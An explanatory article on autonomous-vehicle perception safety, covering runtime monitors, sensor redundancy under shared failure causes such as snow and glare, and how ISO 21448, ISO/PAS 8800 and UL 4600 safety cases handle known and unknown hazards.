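The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what the vehicle does in response. Ferreira and colleagues find that most studies cover only how to raise the alarm, although choosing the response can be harder. Handing control to a person is risky if they have little time to react, and emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway. A simpler backup controller would be safer, but one that doesn't need learned perception is difficult to build. A vehicle could respond in stages, for example by slowing slightly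 after a weak warning and stopping only if several monitors agree. To judge whether this helps, a tester has to run the same drives with and without the monitor and count the crashes it prevents and the trips it interrupts.

### Redundant sensors and shared causes

The benefit of combining cameras, LiDAR and radar on one vehicle depends on how the system combines their outputs. Suppose each of the three sensors independently misses 5% of pedestrians and falsely detects an object in 5% of empty scenes.

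| Sensors that must report an object | Pedestrians missed | Empty scenes with a false object |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.01% | 14% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 14% | 0.01% |

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that takes a majority vote among several independent perception models. Within a safety zone around the planned path, more than half of the models must confirm an object before the system uses it. If the models' outputs differ too much, the monitor raises a safety flag and excludes the inconsistent results. But an object that only one model detects may be a real pedestrian, so the vehicle should still respond to the flag even if the vote rejects the object.

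The figures in the table also assume that the sensors fail independently, but heavy snow can impair several at once. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 1% of pedestrians in normal weather and 50% in heavy snow, and that 1% of encounters happen in heavy snow. Both sensors miss the pedestrian in a quarter of snowy encounters, and about 1 pedestrian in 385 overall. If they failed independently with the same average miss rates, both would miss about 1 in 4,500.

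Adding a sensor with different weaknesses therefore helps, even if it is less accurate. In this example, a second LiDAR with the same miss rates would reduce the combined misses to about 1 in 800 at best. A radar that misses 5% of pedestrians in all weather would reduce them to about 1 in 7,700, although its average miss rate is more than three times the LiDAR's. Radar usually works better than cameras or LiDAR in falling snow, but its resolution is lower, and ice can cover its housing too.

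Tian and colleagues identified strong light, sleet and bumpy roads as conditions that can disturb a camera and a LiDAR at the same time. In their simulations, strong light on the LiDAR alone caused safety violations in an average of 66 of 100 scenarios, and an overexposed camera caused them in 28. Light that affected both sensors was especially harmful because neither could compensate for the other. A test that distorts one sensor at a time would miss this effect.

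Camera and LiDAR models can also fail together because of shared gaps in their training data. If developers train both models on the same drives, and those drives include no overturned lorries, both could miss one on the road. A monitor that relies on disagreement between the models would then raise no alarm.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single test or monitor is enough to justify putting a driverless vehicle on the road, so developers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

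For a shuttle that may operate only when visibility is at least 100 metres, the part of the safety case about fog might make three claims:

- The shuttle detects pedestrians early enough to stop whenever visibility is at least 100 metres.
- Its monitor recognises thicker fog.
- It then comes to a safe stop.

Tests with artificial fog can support the first two claims, but the developer also needs recordings of real fog to show that these tests are good predictors of performance in real fog. The third claim requires closed-loop tests.

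Three documents guide this work. The oldest, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022). It addresses hazards that can arise even when every component works as designed, such as a perception model missing a pedestrian. The earlier ISO 26262 series deals with faults such as a broken chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce the known hazards by improving the system or restricting its use, and they look for unknown hazardous scenarios. The aim is to make the remaining risk acceptably small rather than zero.

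Perturbation tests fit mainly into the work on known hazards. ISO 21448 lists poor robustness to variations in sensor input as a possible cause of hazardous behaviour, and recommends injecting "potential triggering conditions" as one way to test for it. Adding glare to a recording is an example. For unknown hazardous scenarios, the standard has a separate evaluation of the remaining risk. One of its example targets is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 30,000 hours without hazardous behaviour to show with 95% confidence that it happens less than once in 10,000 hours.

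ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this approach to AI. According to its introduction, AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so ISO instead sets out principles for a separate safety argument for each project. The document also applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, so a learned monitor like TRIM needs evidence of its own. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) explains how a monitor can support a safety case by detecting when the AI component fails without warning and putting the vehicle into a safe state. The strength of that argument depends on the monitor's detection rate. At TRIM's 80% setting, for example, one error frame in five would raise no alarm.

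*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to generate artificial edge cases, both to find gaps in the data and to check the limits of a model's robustness. Perturbation tests have a clear role here, but the paper adds that the document does not specify how to carry out and measure such checks. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers address remaining unknowns partly after release. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive safety requirements both from a definition of the input space and from weaknesses that appear in operation.

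*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into testable targets for its AI components. An engineer cannot tell from a limit of one serious crash per 100 million kilometres, for instance, what share of pedestrians a detector may miss. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds both ISO documents incomplete for large language models in vehicles, which would be a problem for anyone using such a model to check the ODD. In February 2026, ISO listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

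UL 4600 covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the standard provides criteria for assessing a safety case but does not prescribe what the case should look like. Perturbation tests therefore matter only as evidence for particular claims, and the developer has to show that they support those claims. UL 4600 also lists topics to consider. According to its scope statement, reproduced in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, these lists are not exhaustive and design teams are expected to add to them.

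A developer shows conformance through a self-audit and an independent assessment. The assessor may be a company employee, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, though Philip Koopman, the standard's principal author, encourages companies to use an outside body. There is no special certificate, and Koopman says of the assessor's approval that "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

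### Hazards missing from the argument

A safety case can be well argued and still leave out the hazard that causes a crash. If a developer lists 50 hazards and has strong evidence that the vehicle can handle each one, the conclusion that the vehicle is safe still depends on the list being nearly complete, and none of the 50 sets of tests provides evidence of that. An assessor who checks the reasoning may notice something missing, but could overlook a hazard such as a chain across a driveway just as easily as the engineers did. In line with this, the scope statement of UL 4600 describes the standard's own requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

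Defenders of safety cases reply that nobody should treat one as finished when the vehicle goes on sale. The developer has to keep comparing its assumptions with data from the road. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators for this purpose. Suppose the safety case assumes that the detector loses track of a nearby pedestrian for more than half a second no more than once every 10,000 kilometres on average. If the fleet records four such cases in its first 10,000 kilometres, the assumption is probably wrong, because even if the true rate were that high, four or more would occur only about 2% of the time. The developer then has to correct the model, restrict the ODD or revise the argument. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the argument, and approving a model again after retraining.

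Monitors can make field data more useful by marking failures that didn't end in a crash. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, records of inconsistent perception results become training data for later versions of the models. But if every sensor misses a hazard, there is no disagreement to record, and engineers may learn of the miss only from a collision.

Field data also reveal common problems much sooner than rare ones. If a hazard occurs once in 10 million miles on average, a fleet that drives 2.5 million miles before the next software update has only a 22% chance of encountering it in that time. Until it does, passengers and other road users are exposed to a risk that isn't in the safety case.
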